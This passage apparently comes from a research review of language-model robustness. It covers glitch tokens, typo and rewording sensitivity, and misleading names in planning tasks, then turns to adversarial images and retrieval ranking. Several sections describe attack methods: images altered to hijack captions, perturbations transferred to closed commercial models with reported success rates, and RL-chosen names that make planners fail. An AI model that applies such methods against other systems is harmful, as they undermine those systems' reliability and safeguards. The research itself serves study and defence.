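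Another method relies on the tendency of glitch tokens to lie near one another in embedding space. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, linked neighbouring embeddings into a graph, divided it into clusters, tested samples and kept the clusters with many failures. They also introduced the three tests that later studies adopted, in which a model has to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters. In one example, an OpenAI model correctly answered a question about the game studio Nitrome, but wrote about curry dishes when they deleted a space so that the tokenizer produced "TheNitrome".

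In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used activations to find glitch tokens instead. They tested a random 10% of the vocabulary with a repetition prompt and recorded the attention weights and feed-forward values in some of the later layers. They compressed these records to 75 numbers per token and trained a simple classifier to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. They then ran it on the rest of the vocabulary and retested every token it flagged. In Llama-2, the two groups differed most in layers 19 to 31 of 32, so the later layers seem to amplify the disturbance rather than correct it. The method found 64% of the glitch tokens in five models, compared with 27% for the clustering method. Li and colleagues had reported 63% for clustering on a different set of models, so these results may not carry over to other models.

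A gradient can also guide the search. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, looked for tokens that leave the model unsure what to output when it should repeat them. They measured this uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Starting from one token, the method uses the gradient to estimate the entropy of others, with the same formula that HotFlip uses for the loss. Because that estimate is unreliable over long distances, the method considers only the 32 nearest tokens. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from whichever has the highest measured entropy. Among the first 1,000 tokens it tested in each of ten models, an average of 612 were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method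 found. A search for high entropy could still miss a token that a model misreads with confidence, as ChatGPT may have done with "distribute".

### What counts as a glitch token?

In *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues applied the three tests to every vocabulary entry of ten models. For example, "fortawesome" is a single token. When asked about it, a model described a game about building forts, but when asked about "fort awesome", with a space, it described a library of icons.

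They define a glitch token as one for which the model fails at least one of the three tests. The table shows how the number of glitch tokens depends on this choice.

| A token counts if the model fails to | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| repeat it | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| repeat it or spell it | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

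Counting characters is hard for a model even with familiar words, because it receives tokens, not letters. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so they think the failures are mostly specific to particular tokens. That does not show that the failing tokens lacked training, since the characters in some well-learned words may be harder to count.

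The extra tests nearly double the count in Llama-3.1-8B, but they explain little of the gap with earlier work. Tang and colleagues' repetition test alone flags 11,733 tokens, 21 times the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama-3-8B, which has the same vocabulary size. Most of the difference comes from what counts as a failed repetition. Land and Bartolo required a probability below 1% in every prompt and tested only the 2% of tokens that looked least trained. Tang and colleagues counted one inexact answer to one prompt as a failure, which could include a reply that drops a leading space. The gap is even larger for Llama-2, where Zhang and colleagues used a single repetition prompt and flagged 6,425 of 32,000 tokens, compared with Land and Bartolo's 20.

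The broad count also depends on how capable the model is. Llama-3.1-70B has the same vocabulary as the 8B version but fails on 15,878 tokens, 28% fewer than the smaller model's 22,026. Rumbelow and Watkins had earlier classed 133 of the 374 tokens that gave GPT models trouble as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The second group were mostly word fragments, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty". The broad count therefore includes both slips like this and tokens whose vectors the model never learned, and most of the entries are probably mild cases.

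### Repair by substitution

The simplest repair is to delete the rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues found that this can do more harm than good. The token "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer also uses it to build "Infrastructure". Without the rule, "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens and the model fails on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting such rules repaired 37% of glitch tokens but broke 10% of normal ones, and the share of failing tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

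GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces glitch tokens after it has run. For each one, the method prepares a substitute in advance:

1. It lists the ways to write the same string with tokens that passed all three tests.
2. It ranks these sequences by how often their parts and neighbouring pairs fail a few quick tests, and keeps the best eight.
3. It runs the model on full prompts with each sequence. A sequence must pass three compulsory tests, and 12 further tests determine its score.
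4. It checks the winner on four new tests and saves it only if it passes all of them.

The score is

(failed tests now passed ÷ 12) − 2 × (passed tests now failed ÷ tests passed originally) − 0.02 × (added tokens ÷ 8)

Suppose the model originally passed 3 of the 12 tests, and a substitute with two extra tokens fixes 8 of the 9 failures. If it breaks nothing, its score is 0.667 − 0 − 0.005 = 0.662. If it breaks one of the three original passes, its score is 0.667 − 0.667 − 0.005 = −0.005, and the method rejects it, because a substitute must score above 0.05.

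When a listed token appears in a user's text, GlitchPatch looks up its substitute tokens and passes those to the model instead, leaving the text itself unchanged. Across the ten models, this repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average and cut the mean failure rate from 14.9% to 2.3%. The best earlier method, which adds a small trained component to the model, repaired 70.7%. Zhang and colleagues' method of adjusting activations repaired 24.6% in this comparison, although it had repaired about 50% in their own tests. GlitchPatch never replaces normal tokens, so it cannot break one that is tested on its own.

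The high repair rate supports the view that the fault lies in the vocabulary entry, since the model can usually handle the same string when it is split into different pieces. Choosing the split separately for each glitch token matters, because splitting all of them into single characters or bytes repaired only 51% in Qwen3.8-27B, even with no limit on the number of pieces.

The gain is smaller on tasks closer to ordinary use. Tang and colleagues asked five models to answer questions about names containing glitch tokens, copy text exactly and complete identifiers in code. The method raised accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. Part of the difference may arise because the method chooses substitutes using reworded versions of the three tests that produce the 85.1% figure. It also has no substitute for 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, mostly because they are already single bytes or very short.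 Developers have to rebuild the list whenever they change the model, and rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs.

In the same experiments, a glitch token rarely made a model fail all 12 scoring tests. GlitchPatch saves a substitute only if the model passes at least one of these tests with the original token. With the minimum score set to zero, it still saved substitutes for 94.8% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, so the model must have passed at least one test on each of those tokens. Some tests, such as whether a length falls within a given range, are easy to pass by guessing.

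### Reports from newer models

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, but some of the sources they cite are weaker than others. For GPT-6, they cite only a user's bug report on OpenAI's forum about an "infinite token repetition loop". A model can get stuck repeating itself for many reasons, so a loop alone is not evidence of a badly learned token.

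Hruss (2026), in *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, found that a short prompt that announced further text and then stopped at a dash made Claude Opus 5 write what looked like another user's message. Hruss first suspected a leak of other people's prompts, then concluded that the model was completing a prompt it had treated as unfinished. *What Claude Saw Below* also describes the trigger as an incomplete thought. Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* covers 649 trials with punctuation, including a row of spaced hyphens that may have the same effect. These prompts consist of common words and punctuation that the model handles normally elsewhere, so the cause seems to be their arrangement rather than an under-trained vector.

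The evidence for GPT-5 is much better. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) searches for unusual tokens using the published embeddings of the gpt-oss models, which share a vocabulary with GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The model seems to have learned roughly what the token means but not how to write it. Finke also asked models to translate Chinese tokens, many of them advertising phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 failed all four attempts on 19 of the 49 tokens he lists, while Claude 4 translated every one correctly.

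Land and Bartolo's method looks for short embeddings, but the tokens that GPT-5 could not translate had unusually long ones. A search for short embeddings alone would have missed them. A commenter warned that many factors affect an embedding's length, including how the developers apply weight decay and whether the model has tied embeddings.

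## When do typos, rewording and unfamiliar names degrade understanding?

Researchers test a model's understanding of a text indirectly, by editing the text and checking whether the model's answer changes when it should. A model is oversensitive if its answer changes after an edit that preserves the meaning, and excessively invariant if its answer stays the same after an edit that alters the meaning in a way that matters to the answer.

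*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of oversensitivity, in which typing errors in a school mathematics problem changed a model's answer from 14, which was correct, to 4, a number copied from the question. Models can also show excessive invariance, which means their answer stays the same when it should change. If a problem says that Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2, the total is 16. Changing the 9 to an 8 makes the total 15, but a model with excessive invariance still answers 16, perhaps because it has memorised the original problem.

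Most of the studies below test only for oversensitivity. For example, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) sorts edits into seven families, each with five levels of severity, and the model should give the same answer after rewording or padding. A model that ignored its input would pass such a test perfectly, so unchanged answers are evidence of understanding only if the model also answers the original questions well.

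### How marking can exaggerate the problem

A model can understand a reworded question and still be marked wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 wordings of the instructions. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. These scores came from the usual automatic marking, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options instead of checking a written reply. When a second language model judged whether each written reply matched the correct answer, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

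The wording still had some effect. Human markers checked the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, they gave the same verdict under all 12 wordings. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%.

### Typos, and numbers that change

Zhu and colleagues added a typo to 10% of the words in each question, either by replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. The table shows accuracy averaged over four benchmarks.

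| Model | Original text | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

Swapping letters cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K mathematics problems from 84.5% to 56.9%. Inserting fillers such as "um" and "you know" left accuracy almost unchanged at 84.0%, so added length did not cause the drop.

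Swapped letters did the most damage in mathematics, and much of that damage came from swaps in numerals. When a swap changed a numeral, 77% of previously correct answers became wrong, compared with 33% when swaps changed only words. Swapping the digits of 14 gives 41, which changes the problem, although Zhu and colleagues describe their edits as preserving the meaning. Answers are still scored against the original problem, so a model that correctly solves the altered one gets no credit, while a model that recalls the original answer from memory does. The 33% is therefore a better measure of the effect of misspelled words.

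They also restored the original tokens, which brought accuracy fully back, and concluded that the models' reasoning was intact. But restoring the tokens recreates the original question, so accuracy was bound to recover. The result cannot show whether the models failed to read the damaged text or failed to reason about it.

### How much of the variation comes from wording?

*Brittlebench*, which first appeared in March 2026, covers more kinds of edit. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and six open models on established benchmarks, including GSM8K and a programming test. They made four kinds of change:

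- word-level errors, such as typos, split words and extra spaces
- padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the question
- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote

For each kind, the table gives the fall in accuracy from the most harmful edit, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
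|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical edit does less harm. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2 points. The large drops from padding are also hard to attribute to lost understanding, since a stray quotation mark hardly makes a question more difficult. The test requires the model to answer with an option's letter, so part of the drop may come from answers in the wrong format, as in Hua and colleagues' work. Paraphrases, which change the text most, lowered scores the least for nearly every model.

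To separate the effect of wording from the difficulty of the questions, the researchers split up the variance of the marks, where 1 is a correct answer and 0 a wrong one. Let pᵢ be the share of the versions of question i that the model answers correctly. Then

total variance = (variance of pᵢ across questions) + (average of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ))

The first part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second is large when the same question goes right in one wording and wrong in another. Suppose that two models each answer half of all versions of four questions correctly:

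| Model | Share of versions correct (pᵢ) | Variance from questions | Variance from wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Two hypothetical models, A and B, can both have an accuracy of 50% even if wording accounts for none of the variation in A's results and half of it in B's. In the actual tests, wording accounted for about half of the variation in most open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones.

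These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and any randomness in a model's answers therefore counts as an effect of wording. Guessing also inflates the share. If a model guesses among four options and its guess changes with every rewording, pᵢ is about 0.25 for every question and the formula attributes nearly all the variation to wording. This may be why wording accounted for over half of the variation on GPQA, although the paper suggests that many models have reached similar competence on the benchmarks where wording dominates.

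Extra computation at answer time improved accuracy more than robustness to edits. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, it corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it made wrong, but the average drop caused by the most harmful word-level edits only decreased from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### Irrelevant text and hidden changes

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before benchmark questions. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, and measured the change in its share of correct answers. Their instability score is the average size of this change, regardless of direction. If half of the questions gained 10 points and half lost 10, overall accuracy would stay the same but instability would be 10. They also subtracted the change that random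 variation in the answers would produce alone.

With reasoning switched off, the results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Average fall on the worst-hit 10% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
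| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Even ten tokens of invented words had a measurable effect. The affected questions differed from model to model, and the average correlation between two models' changes was zero. Ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected than clear ones. The cause therefore seems to be mostly the model rather than badly written questions, and a developer cannot find the affected questions by reading them.

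### Planning with misleading names

A planning problem stays the same even if every name in it is changed. In Blocks World, for example, a model must rearrange stacks of blocks, and the text defines what each action does and when it is allowed. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a version that replaces "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3". A conventional planning program works only from the definitions, so renaming doesn't affect it.

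Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, compared names that were random English words with names chosen to cause failure. They trained a small language model to propose the second kind, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it whenever another model's plan failed. They used a planning program to check that every renamed problem still had a solution. The table shows how often DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, produced a working plan.

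| Task and method | Model | Original names | Random words | Chosen names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, plan written in one go | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock a door, plan written in one go | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Unlock a door, model writes code to solve it | DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 93% | 3% |
| Go to an object, plan written in one go | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Go to an object, feedback after each action | DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 99% | 92% |
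| Blocks World, plan written in one go | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |

The paper reports falls of over 70% in success, which matches the most affected cases. Averaged over all 24 combinations of task, method and model, success fell from 89% with the original names to 72% with random words, which were merely unfamiliar, and to 41% with names chosen to cause trouble. Feedback after each action almost removed the effect in the simplest task, but not in the others.

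Obadinma and Zhu then asked DeepSeek-R1 to translate each name into an ordinary word, using the rest of the problem as a guide. It recovered the function of most names, even in the vocabularies with which it had failed to plan, and usually planned successfully once its translations replaced the names in the problem. The renamed text must therefore have contained enough information, and the model could extract it when that was its only task.

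Obadinma and Zhu suggest that models struggle to interpret names and plan at the same time. But the request to translate also alerted the model to the odd names and gave it a separate attempt at them. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model is unable to do both at once or just does not translate first unless asked. The model's written reasoning is consistent with either explanation. When the task was to go to an object, the reasoning contained about 34 self-correcting words such as "wait" with vocabularies that rarely caused failure, but only about 4 with vocabularies that usually did.

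### Predicting which combinations will fail

A model can also fail on plain, correctly spelled words when they are combined. It may correctly answer who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born, yet fail when asked for the birth year of the author of *1984*. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such failures without asking the model the combined question.

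They started from the interference that superposition causes, which should be stronger the closer together two concepts' directions lie. For a set of n directions a₁ to aₙ, their measure of interference is

interference = the largest value, over all i, of (1 ÷ n) × (sum of |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)| over all other directions j)

For two concepts, this is half the absolute cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 at 90°, 0.25 at 60° and 0.43 at 30°.

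To get the directions, the researchers ran the model on each simple question separately and recorded the activation at the last token. Activations also depend heavily on properties like the topic and type of prompt, which would dominate the comparison, so they grouped the activations by these properties and subtracted each group's average.

They first tried the measure on small networks trained to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Training on between 4% and 80% of the possible commands produced networks with different arrangements of concepts. Within each network whose accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect, commands with more interference failed more often.

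The next test gave Llama-3.2-3B two-step factual questions, using only those where it answered each step correctly on its own. After the researchers grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855. Results were similar in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

Averaging removes most of the noise, so a correlation between groups is usually much stronger than one between individual questions, and −0.855 overstates how well the measure predicts a single answer. The method also needs some combined questions with known results to choose which layer to measure, and Lu and colleagues used 10% of the data for this. They did not change the angle between two concepts to see whether accuracy would change too, so interference may not be the cause. Still, the measure can rank questions by risk before anyone writes them out in full, which a test based on typos or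 paraphrases cannot do.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

Accuracy can also make a model look steadier than it is, because a correct answer may come with a faulty explanation. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes that would leave the answer correct but make the explanation faulty, using five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They made each model answer before explaining, because in the usual order a mistake in the reasoning would often have carried over into the answer.

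Researchers inserted scraps of text such as "dw" and "amps-bal" into a question about the total of three people's 9, 5 and 2 balloons. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 still answered 16, but its explanation counted "amps-bal" as a fourth person with two balloons and reached 18. The model then wrote that 18 did not match its answer. The researchers had used a language model to screen the edits for changes in meaning, but a reader might also wonder whether "amps-bal" was a name.

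Inserting tokens led models to give a right answer with wrong reasoning on 4 to 14% of the questions they had originally answered correctly, averaged over three benchmarks. Small perturbations of the embeddings did so on 6 to 15%. Inserted tokens much more often made the answer wrong, which happened on 30 to 50% of these questions. Choosing the tokens by search did little better than inserting them at random. On GSM8K, random tokens broke Llama-3-8B's reasoning in 10.0% of cases and chosen tokens in 14.7%.

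An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have produced that answer. The results therefore show that such explanations are an unreliable guide to how the model reached it. The results are weaker evidence about models that reason before they answer. Answering first also greatly reduced accuracy, and the five models solved only 10 to 25% of the original GSM8K problems this way.

### Are stronger models steadier?

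Edits usually affect larger models less, though not in every comparison. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests small models built for quick decisions. Typos in 20% of characters changed 16.0% of answers from the model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% from the one with 4 billion and 6.0% from the one with 9 billion. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, neighbouring-key typos lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 18 points, while the newer Llama-3.3-70B lost 1 point in one sample of 100 questions and 5 in another.

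The benefit of a larger model depends on the kind of disturbance and seems to level off. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models lost less accuracy to distracting text, but the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters did almost equally well. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted errors in a chain of reasoning and had models continue it. Robustness to false arithmetic rose from about 0.42 in the smallest models to between 0.80 and 0.90 in the largest. It rose much less for skipped or unnecessary steps, which even small models handled well. The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, so the trend among the largest models is approximate.

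Larger models are not always more robust. In Brittlebench, Qwen3-8B lost more performance on average than Qwen3-4B, and GPT-5 lost more than Qwen3-32B. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), models had to make a four-step deduction among irrelevant rules. Qwen3.5-9B solved every problem with 128 irrelevant rules, while the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64.

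Training a model to answer requests can improve its accuracy while making it less stable. Zhang and colleagues measured instability on MMLU at 3.7 points for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 6.3 points for the version trained this way. The same kind of training raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy from 58.5% to 78.5%, but increased the average drop on the worst-hit tenth of questions from 24.5 to 40.7 points.

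Reasoning before answering had opposite effects in two tests of GPT-5.4. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text, a low level of reasoning sharply reduced the model's instability, although raising the level from medium to high did not reduce the worst falls further. In the test with neighbouring-key typos, a high level of reasoning increased the fall in accuracy from 9.3 to 14.7 points. This may be because irrelevant text leaves the question intact, so the model can return to it, while a typo damages the question itself, and longer reasoning can build on the misreading. But the typo test used only 400 questions, and the gap in accuracy between the two settings is about twice the expected sampling error.

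### Conditions that make failure more likely

An edit does the most harm when it damages information that the text gives only once. When Zhu and colleagues swapped letters in mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence, accuracy fell by 21.0 points if the swaps were in the relevant part and by 2.5 points if they were in the irrelevant sentence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* shows that repetition helps. Heavy typos changed 28% of the smallest model's answers on a test of sentence logic, but at most 3% on descriptions of patients, where several details support the same decision.

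Arbitrary names seriously hinder a model when it has to discover what they mean. In *Show-Harness* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro controlled a robot using six movement commands. It did almost as well with arbitrary symbols as with ordinary names when the instructions defined each symbol. Without definitions, it had to learn their meanings by trying them out, and it succeeded in only 1 of 20 trials. The planning problems of Obadinma and Zhu defined their actions, but in terms of other misleading names.

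Irrelevant text is more likely to change a model's answer when the model is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.21 between a model's uncertainty about a question and the size of the change, using separate sets of answers to measure each. Uncertainty did not predict whether the change would help or hurt.

Edits can also do more damage together than separately. In Brittlebench, some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45 points, and the order of the edits affected the result.

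A model is also more likely to fail on an unedited question if the question combines concepts that the model represents in similar directions. Lu and colleagues found this for two-step questions and for facts in other languages. The model recalled a fact less often in another language when its representation of the fact in English was closer to the directions typical of that language. The main exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because that model learned many facts directly in Chinese and does not need to combine the fact with the language.

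## Do image input and document search open the same weakness?

Someone who can only send text to a language model cannot give it the altered vectors that make it output hundreds of chosen tokens. Fort points out two exceptions. Models that accept images turn the pixels into vectors and place them among the token embeddings, and some search systems pass documents to the model as vectors instead of text. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also set its vectors directly. Some experimental AI agents send each other vectors instead of text, so each agent can set the vectors that the next one receives.

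### How a picture becomes vectors

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the steps in Gemma 3, an open model from Google:

1. The model cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels.
2. An image encoder, a separate network with about 417 million parameters, computes a vector for each patch.
3. The model averages neighbouring vectors in groups of 16, which leaves 256.
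4. A projector, here a single matrix, converts each of these to the length of a token embedding.

*A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that the language model in Qwen2.5-VL handles image vectors like the embeddings of any other tokens. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, also takes vectors from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the residual stream in the language model's first three layers, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025).

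A slightly different image produces slightly different vectors, because none of these steps uses a lookup table. Someone can adjust about 2.4 million brightness values in an image of this size, but they still have less control than Fort had, because an image can only produce vectors that the encoder can output.

### What altered images do to captions and answers

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured the effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023 that researchers still use for such tests. The team had access to the model's parameters and computed the gradient through the whole model back to the pixels. The table gives averages over two image-captioning datasets and four datasets of questions about images. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the model's captions match human-written ones.

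| Largest change to a pixel | Caption score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100.3 | 54.6% |
| 4/255 | 9.6 | 14.0% |
| 8/255 | 5.1 | 12.5% |
| 8/255, stronger search | 1.1 | 0% |

The stronger search used several reference answers instead of one and retried the images on which the first attempt had failed. Malik and colleagues also tried to make the model produce captions of their choice, and nearly always succeeded. They tested only 25 images with three captions each, and each search took 10,000 steps. In 2023, *Image Hijacks* had already reported that slightly altered images could control such models better than the best text-based methods of the time.

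Malik and colleagues argue that the weakness is mainly in the image encoder. After projection, the vectors of an altered image had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with those of the original. Adding random noise to the altered image raised this to 0.71 and restored much of the model's performance, while the same noise barely affected ordinary images. The adversarial perturbation is therefore fragile. However, noise is a limited defence because it does not protect against an adversary who knows exactly how the system applies it.

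### Do altered images work on other models?

The parameters of commercial models are secret, so an adversary has to design the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the target. Some studies found that it rarely does. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested over 40 models with images designed to bypass safety training, and found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that perturbations designed to disrupt image-text matching had much less effect on captioning, which it attributes to differences in training data, model design and task.

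Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, propose that whether an attack on one network also works on another depends on whether it changes the input or the network's internal vectors. Networks trained on similar data give similar outputs for the same input, so a change to the input tends to affect them all. But they may store the same information along different directions, in which case a change that works on one network's internal vectors is unlikely to work on another's.

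Suppose that network A turns an input into the vector (3, 1) and outputs the first coordinate. Network B stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (1, 3), and outputs the second coordinate. The two networks agree on every input. Adding (0.5, 0) to the internal vector raises A's output from 3 to 3.5 but leaves B's at 3. If B's vectors are instead a random rotation of A's in H dimensions, the best perturbation for A has an average effect on B of about

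√(2 ÷ (π × H))

times its effect on A. With 4,096 dimensions this is 1.2%, and it is as likely to push B's output the wrong way as the right way.

The researchers tested this on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Pixel changes designed for one classifier worked about as well on the others, but changes to internal layers mostly failed on the others. Altered vectors did, however, transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. The activations of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models from different developers.

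All vision-language models take pixels as input, so by this argument alone we would expect altered images to carry over from one model to another. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to the projector. After projection, no two of the models they compared had similar vectors for the same images. When they perturbed the projected vectors directly, the changes did carry over to other models.

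More recent work has had far more success by aiming at what the image seems to show. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, altered each picture until five open models gave it vectors close to those of a second, unrelated picture. They matched the vector for the whole image as well as vectors for groups of patches, and no pixel changed by more than 16/255. They then asked commercial models to describe the altered picture. GPT-4o compared each description with the same model's description of the second picture, and a similarity of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. These are the results from August 2026, on 1,000 pairs of pictures:

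| Model | Success rate | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% | 0.65 |

The standard for success was lenient but excluded unrelated descriptions. On slightly older commercial models, two earlier methods succeeded on fewer than 1% of the same pairs. In a smaller test, ordinary image compression lowered the success rate only from 85.5% to 80.3%.

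A similarity of 0.5 means the descriptions share a main subject but may differ in detail. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used a different method and also applied a threshold of 0.9, at which success fell to 3–5% on GPT-5 and Gemini models and 12–15% on Claude 4.6 models.

The positive and negative results may be compatible. If five encoders all represent an altered picture as a dog, it probably contains patterns that other encoders also associate with dogs, much like the fragile patterns Ilyas and colleagues described. A perturbation tuned to produce one exact text must also pass through a projector that differs from model to model, so it may be less likely to transfer. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) fits this explanation. Its images were designed only to make a classifier detect a chosen object, yet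 that object also appeared in 30% of captions for ordinary photographs and 41% for infrared ones.

Newer models are not consistently harder to mislead. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more resistant than their GPT-4.1 counterparts. In tests by Jia and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

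### How document search ranks texts

Most systems that search documents for a language model give it text. They compute a sentence embedding for each stored passage and for the user's query, find the closest passages and copy their words into the prompt. A change to a sentence embedding therefore affects which passages the model reads, but it does not put altered vectors into the model.

The usual measure of closeness, as Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, is cosine similarity:

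cosine similarity = (dot product of the two vectors) ÷ (length of one × length of the other)

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers. The first two depend on the topic and wording, and the third is positive if the sentence affirms something and negative if it denies it. The query "The horse is white" has the embedding (3, 2, 0.5), whose length is 3.64.

| Stored sentence | Embedding | Dot product | Length | Cosine similarity |
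|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horse is not white | (3, 2, −0.5) | 12.75 | 3.64 | 0.96 |
| The stallion is pale | (2, 3, 0.5) | 12.25 | 3.64 | 0.92 |
| The bus was late | (1, −1, 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 0.23 |

The search ranks the contradiction above the paraphrase, because the third coordinate is small compared with the other two.

### Negation, synonyms and missing words

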